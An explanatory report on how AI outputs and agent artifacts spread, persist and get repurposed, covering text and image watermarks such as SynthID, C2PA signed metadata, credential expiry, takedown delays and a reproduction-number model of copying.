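# Limiting how far AI outputs spread, persist and get repurposed after release

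## What happens to an AI output after release, and where it can be limited

An AI output is text, an image, audio, video or code that an AI system produces. Once someone downloads, posts or forwards it, the company running the system loses direct control of it, and other people can copy it, keep it for years and use it for purposes its maker never intended. To limit this, companies, platforms and legislators have tried hiding statistical patterns in generated images, putting notices on posts, capping how often people can forward a message, deleting material after complaints, and issuing digital keys that stop working after an hour.

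Keys belong on that list because many AI systems now work as agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account, a web browser or a code editor. Agents often leave behind agent artifacts, which are things that outlast the task. An artifact can be a key (a secret string that gives access to a calendar, for example), a note in the agent's memory, a standing instruction, or a skill file (a document the agent loads for a particular kind of job).

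### Spread, persistence and repurposing

Spread means more copies reaching more places. The 2026 football World Cup provides an everyday example. In *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition*, Chowdhury and Chang (2026) collected anime-style football videos from Instagram. They checked 100 by hand, and all were AI-generated. Of the 1,548 videos they could compare, 772 shared visual material with at least one other. These formed 124 groups, 71 of which included videos from more than one account.

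Persistence means copies staying available over time. Most reposting in the same collection happened fast: in the 96 groups with usable dates, the median gap between the earliest and latest post was 1.3 days. But 20 groups were still gaining reposts more than a week later. (The longest gap in the paper is 166.3 days, which is hard to square with a search that covered about 136 days, so the 20 groups are the safer evidence of a long tail.)

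Repurposing means using a copy in a way its maker did not intend. Suppose a chatbot gives one person a fluent but wrong answer, that person quotes it on a website, and other writers and AI systems then repeat it as fact. The research review *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a local error can become widely repeated in this way.

Agent artifacts also spread, persist and get repurposed. A skill file spreads when colleagues pass it around an office. A calendar key that an assistant used to book a trip persists if it still works months later. A thief who uses that key to read the owner's appointments has repurposed it.

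### Where a limit can act

An AI output can be limited at five points: when a model generates the content, when someone uploads it, when someone shares it, while a service stores it, and each time a program uses a credential.

A developer has the most control over an output when its service generates it. It can add a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the content, or attach signed metadata, which is a digitally signed record of the content's provenance. It can also cap how many images one account may generate. These measures cover only the developer's own service. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, expect people to create more content offline on their own devices, where marking is hard to protect from hacking. They work at Microsoft, which co-founded the group behind C2PA, the main standard for signed metadata, so they have no obvious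 reason to exaggerate the problem.

At upload, a platform can read any surviving marks, ask the uploader about the file's origin, add a label or refuse the file. Uploading can also strip or invalidate the signature in a C2PA record, which is valid only while the file's bytes stay the same. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) lists platforms' upload systems among the causes, along with re-encoding, resizing and screenshots.

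When people share content, a platform can limit forwarding or rank a post lower. Li and colleagues point out that without such a step, ranking systems promote whatever draws clicks and watch time, regardless of where it came from. A platform can also delete the copies it stores, but not those saved on people's phones.

A credential works only at a service that accepts it, so the service can check every use and refuse. An image, by contrast, can be viewed on any screen without anyone's approval. Skill files and memory entries also lack this check, because they are text that people and programs can copy like any other.

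### Tools that inform and tools that prevent

Watermarks, signed metadata and labels provide information about an output, while rate limits, expiry dates, removal and scopes (a scope is the set of actions and data a credential allows) prevent some spread or use. This difference is easy to miss in public debate, partly because terms are used inconsistently. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read 43 bills and laws, nearly all American, and found "watermarking" used for anything from one kind of invisible pattern to every method of tracing content. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) distinguishes invisible watermarks, which machines detect, from visible labels, which people read, and a platform may or may not base a label on a watermark.

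A watermark limits an image's spread only if a person or program reads it and acts on it, and people often don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that participants correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still got it wrong even with a label. The report adds that skilled actors can remove watermarks used on their own.

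Prevention does not depend on anyone noticing anything, but it also restricts harmless uses. A forwarding cap, for example, slows a birthday invitation as much as a fake news photo. The two kinds of tool can also work in sequence, as when a platform reads a watermark and then refuses the upload.

### Hashes, signatures, fingerprints and tokens

Four technical ideas recur in almost every attempt to limit outputs or artifacts.

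A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that changing a single bit of the file yields a completely different hash. Comparing hashes can therefore show whether two files are identical, but not whether they are similar.

A digital signature builds on this. The signer's software computes the hash of a file and transforms it with a secret key that only the signer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. By the definitions in NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature gives assurance of who signed the data and that it has not changed since, but does not keep it confidential. Young and colleagues state that valid provenance does not prove that the content is true, and that trust depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

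Unlike an ordinary hash, a fingerprint is designed to stay nearly the same when somebody crops or compresses the content slightly. Chowdhury and Chang used fingerprints to find their repeated videos. They computed a 64-bit code for each face in each video and counted two faces as a match if the codes differed in at most four bits. Fingerprinting doesn't require changing the content, but it does require a registry to compare against, and every comparison carries a risk of a false match. Kazempourradi and colleagues put the tolerable false-match rate for a service with millions of items at one in ten million comparisons or lower. Even at that rate, a query against a million stored items has roughly a one-in-ten chance of producing a false match.

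An access token is a string that lets a program use a service without the owner sharing a password. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, specify the common "bearer" form, which works for whoever presents it. Each token grants access of a certain scope for a certain duration. Agent platforms hold many tokens in one place. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recounts that the AI hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets in its app-hosting service, and advised affected users to replace their credentials.

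### A simple model of copying

Epidemiologists use a quantity called the reproduction number, R, for the average number of new infections that one infection causes. It carries over to copies:

R = attempts per hour × chance of success × hours active

For a post, an attempt is showing it once to a person who might repost it. For malicious code that carries a stolen token, an attempt is trying once to get into another account.

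If each copy gives rise to R further copies on average, and R is below 1, the chain dies out. The average total, counting the original, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1−R). This total rises steeply as R approaches 1. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* contrasts diseases with R at 0.1 and at 0.9, for which the formula gives averages of about 1.1 and 10 cases.

Suppose a copy makes 6 attempts an hour, with a 5% chance of success each time. Over 24 hours, R is 6 × 0.05 × 24 = 7.2, and the third generation alone would hold about 370 copies. Cutting the active time to one hour lowers R to 0.3, for about 1.4 copies in all. That limit is enough only because the copy makes few attempts an hour. At 600 attempts an hour, a one-hour lifetime still gives an R of 30, and copies would have to expire within two minutes for expiry alone to bring R under 1. Combining the one-hour lifetime with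 a cap of 10 attempts an hour gives an R of 0.5, or two copies in all. Because the factors multiply, two limits that are each too weak alone can together bring R under 1.

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, worked out the same mathematics for computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. They showed that whether a worm dies out depends on the total number of attempts it makes, regardless of their speed. A cap of one new connection per second therefore stops fast worms but misses slow ones, so they proposed capping the total over weeks instead. In a month of traffic from 1,645 machines at a US laboratory, the busiest machine contacted about 4,000 distinct addresses, so none would have reached a monthly limit of 5,000. The same limit would, with high probability, have held the Code Red worm, which infected more than 359,000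 machines in 2001, to a few dozen.

| Tool | Factor in R that it acts on |
|---|---|
| Watermark, signed metadata | None directly; chance of success if a platform or reader acts on the mark |
| Label | Chance of success, if viewers become less willing to share |
| Rate limit | Attempts per hour |
| Scope | Chance of success, because fewer targets accept the credential |
| Expiry, revocation (early cancellation) | Hours active |
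| Removal | Hours active, for the copies a platform can find |

The formula gives only averages, and single outbreaks stray far from them. In simulations by Sellke and colleagues with identical settings and an expected total of 58 infected machines, one worm infected 55 machines and another about 300. *Modeling Control Strategies of Respiratory Pathogens* reports that the size of disease outbreaks also varies more near the threshold, and recommends getting well below it. Above 1, the formula describes only the early phase, since later attempts increasingly hit targets that already have a copy. In the small simulated populations of *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, outbreaks finally ended for this reason.

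The formula also treats all copies as alike. A repost by an account with millions of followers counts the same as one by an account with thirty. Audiences also respond more to some posts than to others. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) examined misinformation posts and called a post viral if its interactions put it in the top 1% for its month and medium. AI-generated images made up 1.56 times as large a share of viral image posts as of all image posts, and for video the ratio was 1.25. The formula also leaves out repurposing. Even when R is zero, a single copy can do all the harm if someone misuses it.

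### What researchers measure

The *share of marks that survive* is the fraction of marked items whose mark a detector can still read after a stated set of alterations. This number means little without the list of alterations and the rate of false alarms. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that watermarks and fingerprints together identified 69% of altered image copies in their test. In the same benchmark, the built-in detector for the TrustMark watermark family reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3% of images that had none. Watermarks can also interfere with fingerprint matching. Adding a watermark pushed 62% of images out of matching range for one open fingerprint standard.

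The *share of posts labelled* is the fraction of AI-made posts on which a platform shows a notice. It doesn't measure whether anyone read the notice.

People often confuse two measures of *time to removal*, the time from complaint to deletion and the time from publication to deletion. Platforms tend to report the first, and the median for most is under 24 hours, but the second matters for spread. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated the time from publication using platforms' filings to an EU database for 2024. The average delays were 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. In the paper's simulation of how posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts, average delays under nine hours cut the prevalence and viewing of illegal posts by 95 to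 100%. A one-day delay cut viewing by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days removal made no real difference to prevalence. The filings cover all illegal content, whether or not it was made with AI, and copyright complaints dominate YouTube's. The platform averages are therefore only a rough guide to how fast a platform would take down, say, a fake nude image, and are less useful than the simulated relationship between delay and spread.

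The *time a stolen credential works* runs from the theft until the credential expires or someone revokes it. Direct figures are rare, so researchers instead measure how long credentials stay exposed. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that working credentials that website owners had left in public view stayed there for 12 months on average. The number still active had dropped by only 10% after the first month.

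The *change in sharing* is the difference in how often people pass content on with a limit in place and without it. It is the only one of these measures that tracks spread directly, and it needs a proper comparison group. In the football videos, the second appearance of the same material drew a median of 29% of the first one's views, adjusted for followers and time, so a label added between the two posts would have seemed very effective even if it had no effect. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which engagement fell for posts with AI labels, though engagement includes likes and comments as well as shares. When Li and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, they found little work that followed a limit from the mark through detection and the timing of the response to the effect on an audience. They concluded that nobody yet knew which combinations of controls curb harmful spread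 without suppressing useful content.

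## The text watermark in Claude

On 10 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a help article that it would add a hidden watermark to text written by its Claude models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported the news the next day, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explained the method on 14 August. The watermark was a response to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated content recognizable to machines. In July, Anthropic had become one of around 190 signatories to a code of practice on meeting that requirement.

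Text is harder to mark than images or sound. Software can slightly change many of an image's millions of pixels without anyone noticing, but a paragraph has perhaps a hundred words, and the reader sees every one. A text watermark therefore has to depend on choices between words that would work about equally well, and a text with few such choices can carry only a weak mark.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI switched on

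Anthropic committed to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026, and to adding the mark to older models over time. By 3 December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. Thirteen, including the newest, Fable 5.2, are listed without caveats. For the other six (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k settings, which control how freely a model picks less likely words. Opus 3 also has no listed text watermark on partners' cloud services.

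The mark applies worldwide, in Anthropic's own apps, in its coding tool and in products that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic says it applies the mark beyond the EU because it does not yet have a durable way to restrict it by region. The mark contains no information about the user, the user's employer or the conversation.

Watermark detection is in private preview, open to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations, European civil society groups, and some businesses that have to check their own output. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people cannot test a text at all. Someone who sees a Claude-written post on a social network cannot check whether Claude wrote it, so only a platform or fact-checker with access could use the watermark to slow the post's spread.

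OpenAI's watermark applies more narrowly. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which OpenAI published on 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would mark eligible text only for users in the EU, starting over the following weeks. Developers anywhere could turn the mark on for selected models, but it was off by default. So an essay that ChatGPT writes for a student in Brazil has no mark, whereas the same essay from a current Claude model has one.

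OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organizations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anyone can upload an image or audio file to the company's public verification tool, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

OpenAI had shelved an earlier text watermark, partly for commercial reasons. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* describes a company survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it marked their text. A legal duty on all providers to mark text reduces that concern, because users then have fewer unmarked services to switch to.

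### How SynthID-Text works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to follow "The weather today was cold and", but "sugary" is not. A random number normally determines which token is chosen. The kind of watermark Anthropic uses changes the source of that randomness without changing the model's probabilities.

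Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. It works in four steps:

1. The software feeds a secret key and the few preceding text tokens into a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random but come out the same for anyone who repeats it with the same inputs. The function gives each candidate a score, which in the simplest version is 0 or 1.
2. The software draws several candidates according to the model's own probabilities. A very likely word can fill several places.
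3. The candidates meet in pairs, as in a tennis tournament. The one with the higher score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. Each further round uses a fresh set of scores, until one candidate is left and becomes the next text token. Three rounds take eight candidates.
4. To test a text later, the detector uses the key to work out the scores of the words that actually appear, and averages them. A person writing without the key picks high-scoring and low-scoring words equally often, so the average stays near 0.5. Tournament winners tend to have high scores, which pushes the average up.

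The method is public. According to *Text Watermarking* (2026), a provider only has to keep the seed secret. The seed is the number from which the pseudorandom scores are generated.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the idea at OpenAI in 2022. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes his description from November of that year, in which a pseudorandom function selects each text token instead of a random number, and only the model's owner knows the key. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson writes that SynthID builds on his scheme and that he never published a paper about the scheme. In his version, which the technical literature calls Gumbel-max, the keyed numbers fully determine the next word, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. SynthID-Text avoids this because the draws in the second step are still random.

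Google DeepMind published the tournament in *Nature* in October 2024, under the title *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Its main appeal is that it can be "distortion-free". *TTMark* (2026), a paper on a newer watermark, defines this as the model picking each word exactly as often as it would without the mark, averaged over all possible keys. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. With two draws, "overcast" loses only if both draws come up "grey", so its chance rises to 75%. After a different run of words, the scores may be reversed and its chance falls to 25%. These shifts cancel out over many sentences, so there is nothing for the reader to notice.

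Google also tested this on real users by serving a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot to part of the traffic and comparing how often people clicked thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Vappingo's *Are AI Companies Watermarking Their Outputs?* says the study covered 20 million responses. Anthropic, summarizing the paper, reports no statistically significant difference in the ratings, and no difference in quality when human raters compared marked and unmarked answers side by side. This is good evidence that people don't mind the mark, or at least that any harm to quality is too small to affect their ratings. The ratings measured only satisfaction, so they don't show how well detection works after the text has left Gemini.

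### Why the mark needs length and choice

The simplest tournament has one round, two draws, and scores that are 0 or 1 with equal chance. If both draws are the same word, that word wins whatever its score, so the expected score is 0.5. If the draws are different words, the winner has the higher of the two scores. Its score is 0 only when both words score 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 0.75.

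The chance of drawing the same word twice is Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of all the candidates. Putting the two cases together gives the expected score of the word that comes out:

0.5 × Σp² + 0.75 × (1 − Σp²) = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − Σp²)

For two equally likely words, Σp² is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625. If one word has a 99% probability and the other 1%, Σp² is about 0.98 and the expected score is about 0.505, barely above chance.

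A detector's ability to pick up the difference depends on how much the average score varies by chance. In unmarked text, each score is like a coin toss, and the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, that is 0.035. A passage made only of 50/50 choices would average 3.5 standard deviations above chance, which only about one in 4,000 unmarked passages would reach. A passage made only of 99/1 choices would average 0.14 standard deviations above chance, too little to distinguish from noise.

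| Length in text tokens | Two equally likely words at each step | 99% against 1% at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 800 | 7.1 | 0.28 |

*Expected signal, in standard deviations above chance, for the one-round example.*

Quadrupling the length of a text only doubles the watermark signal. The 99/1 passage would need about 128,000 text tokens, the length of a novel, to reach 3.5 standard deviations. The real system plays more tournament rounds and so gets more signal from each word choice, but extra rounds add nothing when every candidate in the tournament is the same word.

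In factual text and code, the model often has no choice of word. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is correct. Swapping one term for another can break a program, so the watermark in code has to be mostly in comments and arbitrary choices of terms. OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, show the same pattern. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 text tokens and about 95% of those of 400. The rates for mathematics were "substantially lower".

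Other providers are working on the problem. *TTMark* scores words in pairs, so a forced word followed by a free one still offers some choice. It reports better detection in text where the model has little choice of words. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91 to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for a descendant of Aaronson's scheme. Detection rates depend heavily on passage length, subject and model settings, so comparing Mistral's figures with OpenAI's doesn't show which method is better.

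### Editing, paraphrase and translation

According to Rijo's account of OpenAI's tests, the detection rate for the company's watermark fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed, and the signal mostly disappeared when the text was reworded or translated. An earlier watermark, which OpenAI shelved, was 99.9% effective according to internal documents and withstood simple paraphrasing, but OpenAI found that more thorough rewording easily defeated it. Anthropic has given no figures for Claude's watermark. It says the mark probably survives light editing, but heavy editing, paraphrase or translation can leave nothing to detect.

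In SynthID-Text, each score depends on the preceding words as well as the word itself, so changing one word also spoils the scores of the next few. If a quarter of the words are changed at random, and each score depends on a word and the four before it, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the scores survive. In the one-round example, a 200-token passage of 50/50 choices would drop from 3.5 standard deviations to about 0.8, well below the roughly 2.3 needed for a 1% false-positive rate. This is a plausible explanation for why changing a quarter of the words did so much damage in OpenAI's result, but it isn't a derivation, because OpenAI's system differs in its details.

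Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out how much editing OpenAI's watermark can survive in theory. They describe an edited text by three quantities: its length n, the share ε of positions where the link between word and key survives, and the model's uncertainty δ, which is the chance that it picks anything other than its most likely word. In the one-round example, when δ is small and there is one alternative word, the signal is roughly ε × δ × √n standard deviations. If half of the surviving positions are lost, the text must be four times as long to give the same signal.

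Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that no detector can do fundamentally better than this for textGrain in its basic form, although a cleverer detector can for Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme. In a million-token text where the model departs from its most likely word 1% of the time, and ignoring constants, detecting textGrain requires the link to survive at about 10% of positions, against about 1% for Gumbel-max. OpenAI designed textGrain to limit how much of the model's natural randomness the key controls, so that answers stay varied. The weakness comes from textGrain's particular construction rather than from this goal, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a toy watermark that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable in cases where textGrain does not.

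### What a positive or a missing result proves

A positive result means Claude probably processed the text at some point. It doesn't show who had the ideas, whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, or what anyone has done to it since.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or translate their own drafts could leave an AI signature in them. This is right about translation, where Claude chooses every word, but mostly wrong about proofreading. If Claude picks 20 of the 200 text tokens in a press release and the officer wrote the rest, the signal in the one-round example is at most a tenth of 3.5 standard deviations, far too little to detect. But if the officer asks for a thorough rewrite, the release may well be marked even though the ideas in it are human.

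A detector can also raise false alarms, and the share of its accusations that are false depends on how common AI text is among the essays it checks. Suppose a detector catches 80% of watermarked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 student essays come from Claude, it flags 40 of them and about 10 human ones, so one accusation in five is false. If only 10 come from Claude, it flags 8 of them and about 10 human ones, so more than half of the accusations are false. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, expect professors to misjudge this risk. A professor who hears that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing AI text may well conclude that the student cheated.

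Watermarks could also be forged. In most current schemes, the detector uses the same key as the generator, so anyone who holds the detector could produce text with a genuine-looking mark. Companies have reason to restrict access to their detectors, both to prevent forgery and because repeated queries to an open detector can help people learn to evade it. But restricting access conflicts with the purpose of informing the public.

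A missing mark proves very little. The text may have been written by a person, another company's model, or a Claude model without the mark. It may also have come from a marked model but been thoroughly edited afterwards, or be too short for the mark to be detected. Each company's key works only for its own models, so even a confident negative from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out that ChatGPT wrote the text.

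### Single items or a whole medium

Susser and colleagues at Cornell University accept most of these criticisms but argue that they apply only to using a watermark as forensic evidence about a single item, which is how both critics and enthusiasts treat it. They would rather use watermarks the way epidemiologists use wastewater, to learn how much disease there is in a town without diagnosing anybody. A university would ask how much of its students' work came from an AI, rather than whether a given essay did. If a lot of it did, the university would change its assignments instead of bringing charges against individual students.

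Another example is the preprint server arXiv, which stopped taking unreviewed surveys and position papers in computer science after a flood of AI-written submissions. It based that decision on a rough impression of the growth in AI text, but counting watermarked submissions could have helped measure that growth.

The statistics support them. Suppose a detector catches a share d of marked texts and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The true share of marked texts is then

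(share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose 5% of 100,000 student essays come from Claude, and editing has weakened the watermark so much that the detector catches only 17% of them, while falsely flagging 1% of human essays. It flags 850 Claude essays and 950 human ones. More than half of the flagged students are innocent, so the result is useless for discipline. But it can still be used to estimate what share of the essays came from Claude. The detector flagged 1.8% of all the essays, so the formula gives (1.8 − 1)/(17 − 1), or 5%, with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point.

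To make this estimate, the university has to know d and f. If it assumes that the detector catches 80% of Claude essays, but editing has cut this to 17%, it will report that 1% of essays come from Claude instead of 5%. An error in the false-alarm rate also distorts the estimate. If the true rate is 1.5% and the university assumes 1%, it will report 8% instead of 5%. Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks, unlike wastewater tests, need little outside calibration, because the same people control how the mark goes in and how the detector reads it. This argument is strong for false alarms, and researchers can check that rate on texts written before the mark existed. But it fails for the share of marks that survive, because that depends on what students do to their essays afterwards, which no AI company controls.

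Selective removal of the watermark makes the problem worse, because the people who most want to hide their use of AI will drop out of the count first. Susser and colleagues reply that if a university only measures totals, individual students have no reason to remove it. This is convincing as long as students believe that the university only measures totals. It is less convincing if the university also uses the detector in disciplinary cases, and it does not apply to a spammer who wants to pass for human whether or not anyone is counting. Ordinary rewriting also removes the watermark, even when the writer doesn't intend to.

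Unmarked models are the bigger gap. The authors expected the market to help because a few companies produce most AI text. If those companies marked their output, only a small amount of text, from models that people run themselves, would remain unmarked. By December 2026 the large companies had begun to mark text, but OpenAI's default covers only the EU. At an American university, a count of Claude's watermark would miss everything from ChatGPT. A count of OpenAI's watermark would miss it too, apart from text from services whose developers had opted in. If students moved from Claude to ChatGPT, the measured share would fall even if the amount of AI writing stayed the same. Such a count gives a minimum for AI text, and shows a trend only if people's choice of model and editing habits hold steady.

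Detectors that need no key can help fill the gap. They look for patterns of style, so they also work on text from unmarked models. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four of them on a large collection of human and AI texts. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates near zero, and largely kept its accuracy on passages under 50 words and on text that had gone through "humanizer" tools. On that evidence it beats any text watermark at judging single items, though the test dates from August 2025 and newer models may produce different patterns. A watermark's advantage is that its false-alarm rate follows from the mathematics and does not depend on how people or models write. Running both kinds of detector on the same essays would show roughly how much AI text the watermark misses.

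Researchers also need a representative sample of the medium they are studying, and only the platform can supply one for a social network or a music service. Universities are better placed because they already have their students' essays, and Anthropic lists educational organizations among those that may apply for the detector.

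## Signed metadata and pixel watermarks on OpenAI and Google images

Text copied from a chatbot can only carry a mark in the words themselves, but an image usually travels as a file, which can hold a signed record as well as a watermark in the pixels. Since 2024, OpenAI has attached signed records to the images its tools generate. On 19 May 2026 it added SynthID, Google DeepMind's pixel watermark, which Google also puts on all its own AI-generated images.

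Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded railway station and posts it. A newspaper editor finds a copy and wants to know where it came from. The marks still in that copy determine what the editor can find out.

### What goes into a C2PA record

The signed record follows the C2PA standard. The software that generates the picture builds the record in four steps:

1. It writes statements about the picture, called assertions, such as which tool made it and when. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists "Pure algorithmic media" and "Digital capture sampled from real life" among the standard descriptions.
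2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the record. This "hard binding" ties the record to one exact file.
3. It bundles the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside body called a certificate authority confirms who holds the key.

The result is called a manifest. To check it, the editor's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate authority on a list of trusted ones. Web browsers check websites similarly. According to an older C2PA explainer, the authority that issued the certificate for c2pa.org first checked that the applicant controlled that domain name. C2PA (2025) built on X.509, an existing certificate standard, so that companies could fit the system into software they already had. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a trusted time stamp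 also lets the editor confirm years later that the certificate was valid on the day of signing.

If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest alongside the old one. C2PA recommends doing this only at significant moments, such as when the user exports the file, because signing takes time and may need an online connection. Twenty small adjustments would normally produce one new manifest. If the user deletes a sensitive detail from the old manifest, such as a location, the new one records the deletion.

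### What the signature proves, and how the record gets lost

The record's signature, like any digital signature, shows who signed the file but not whether the picture is true. This matters most for photographs. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* describes someone photographing an AI-generated image with a C2PA camera. The camera signs the photo and can correctly record the device, time and place, but it can't detect that the subject is AI-generated.

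A missing record can also mislead. World Privacy Forum warns that people may trust a picture less if it lacks C2PA data, although some creators do not want to be identified. A photographer in a war zone who leaves out the record for safety may seem less credible than someone who can safely include it.

People often lose the record by accident. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and resizing or re-encoding an image changes it so that the hash no longer matches. An editor who receives the station picture as a screenshot will find no record, as with most ordinary photographs.

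### How SynthID marks an image

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system, which has two neural networks. The encoder adds a mark to a finished picture without visibly changing it. The decoder takes any picture and computes a score that is high if the mark is there.

Google trains the two networks together. Call the original picture x, the encoder f and the decoder g. In each round of training, a random alteration τ, such as compression or a small rotation, changes both the marked picture f(x) and the unmarked one, and the decoder has to classify each of them. Training looks for the f and g that minimize

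average of [error of g on τ(f(x)) + error of g on τ(x)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where d measures how different the two pictures look and ε is the largest difference the designers accept. A larger ε gives a stronger mark that survives more alterations, but people may start to see it. The watermark can also contain a hidden message, such as a code for the model that made the picture. A longer message makes the mark either more fragile or more visible.

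The designers set the false-alarm rate after training. They run the decoder on many unmarked pictures and compare a new picture's score with the scores of those pictures. Suppose they use 9,999 unmarked pictures, and only four score at least as high as the station picture. The chance of an unmarked picture ranking this high is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. If Google tolerates a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the station picture counts as marked. A stricter limit would mean fewer false alarms but more missed marks. At 0.1%, a social network that checked a million unmarked photos would get about 1,000 false alarms. The system can also compare the score with those of marked pictures and give no verdict in unclear cases.

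Google adds its watermark after the model has generated the image, so the same encoder works with every image model. The drawbacks are that the watermark always changes the image slightly and that Google can't update it on images already in circulation. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but the decoder must still detect every old version of the watermark, and any weakness in an old encoder remains in the images it marked.

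### What Google tested and what it keeps private

Google had used SynthID to watermark more than ten billion images and video frames by the time of the paper. That figure is evidence of how widely Google applies the watermark, but not of how often anyone reads it or whether watermarked images spread less.

The published tests cover SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common alterations to 10,000 photographs, with the detection threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. SynthID-O's decoder detected the mark 99.98% of the time when the alterations varied randomly in strength, and 99.72% of the time at the harshest settings. The best competitor, Meta's Watermark Anything Model (WAM), reached 90.6% and about 83%. In a separate study, human raters looked for visual flaws in 1,000 AI-generated pictures with and without marks, and SynthID-O added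 the fewest flaws.

These are very strong results, but Google chose the alterations and had designed SynthID around a similar list, which put competitors trained for other alterations at a disadvantage. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the version on Google's own images. Google also keeps that version's encoder, decoder and secret keys private, and when the paper came out, only trusted testers could use the checking service. OpenAI's version may be close to SynthID-O, since OpenAI also gets SynthID through a partnership, but this is a guess.

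### Finding a lost record

Software can also use a watermark's hidden message to find a C2PA record that someone has stripped from the file. C2PA calls this link a soft binding. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes a watermark that contains a short identifier and the place where a copy of the record is stored. If the station picture had such a mark, the editor's software could read the identifier from a screenshot, fetch the record online and display it.

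Looking up a fingerprint of the screenshot in a registry can do the same job. Each method can also be used to check the other. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* points out that if someone copied a watermark onto an unrelated picture, a fingerprint inside the signed record would not match that picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints on C2PA's list of soft-binding methods as of September 2026.

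C2PA rightly forbids using a soft binding in place of the hash, since the recovered record describes the original picture and the copy may be different. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 6,000 edited images by changing between 1 and 25% of each picture. One of the better fingerprints still ranked the right original first for 97.9% of them. That makes it excellent for finding the record, but it also means that a match doesn't show whether someone has, for example, pasted a body into the flooded station. The editor has to compare the copy with the original, and software can help by aligning the two. In the same tests, a standard method aligned 95.6% of the edited copies with their originals.

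OpenAI's May announcement describes SynthID as a way to preserve a signal of origin when the record is gone. It doesn't mention using SynthID to look up the record.

### How open watermarks cope with ordinary changes

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 tested watermarks that anyone can download, but not SynthID. Their results show how hard it is to make a watermark that lasts.

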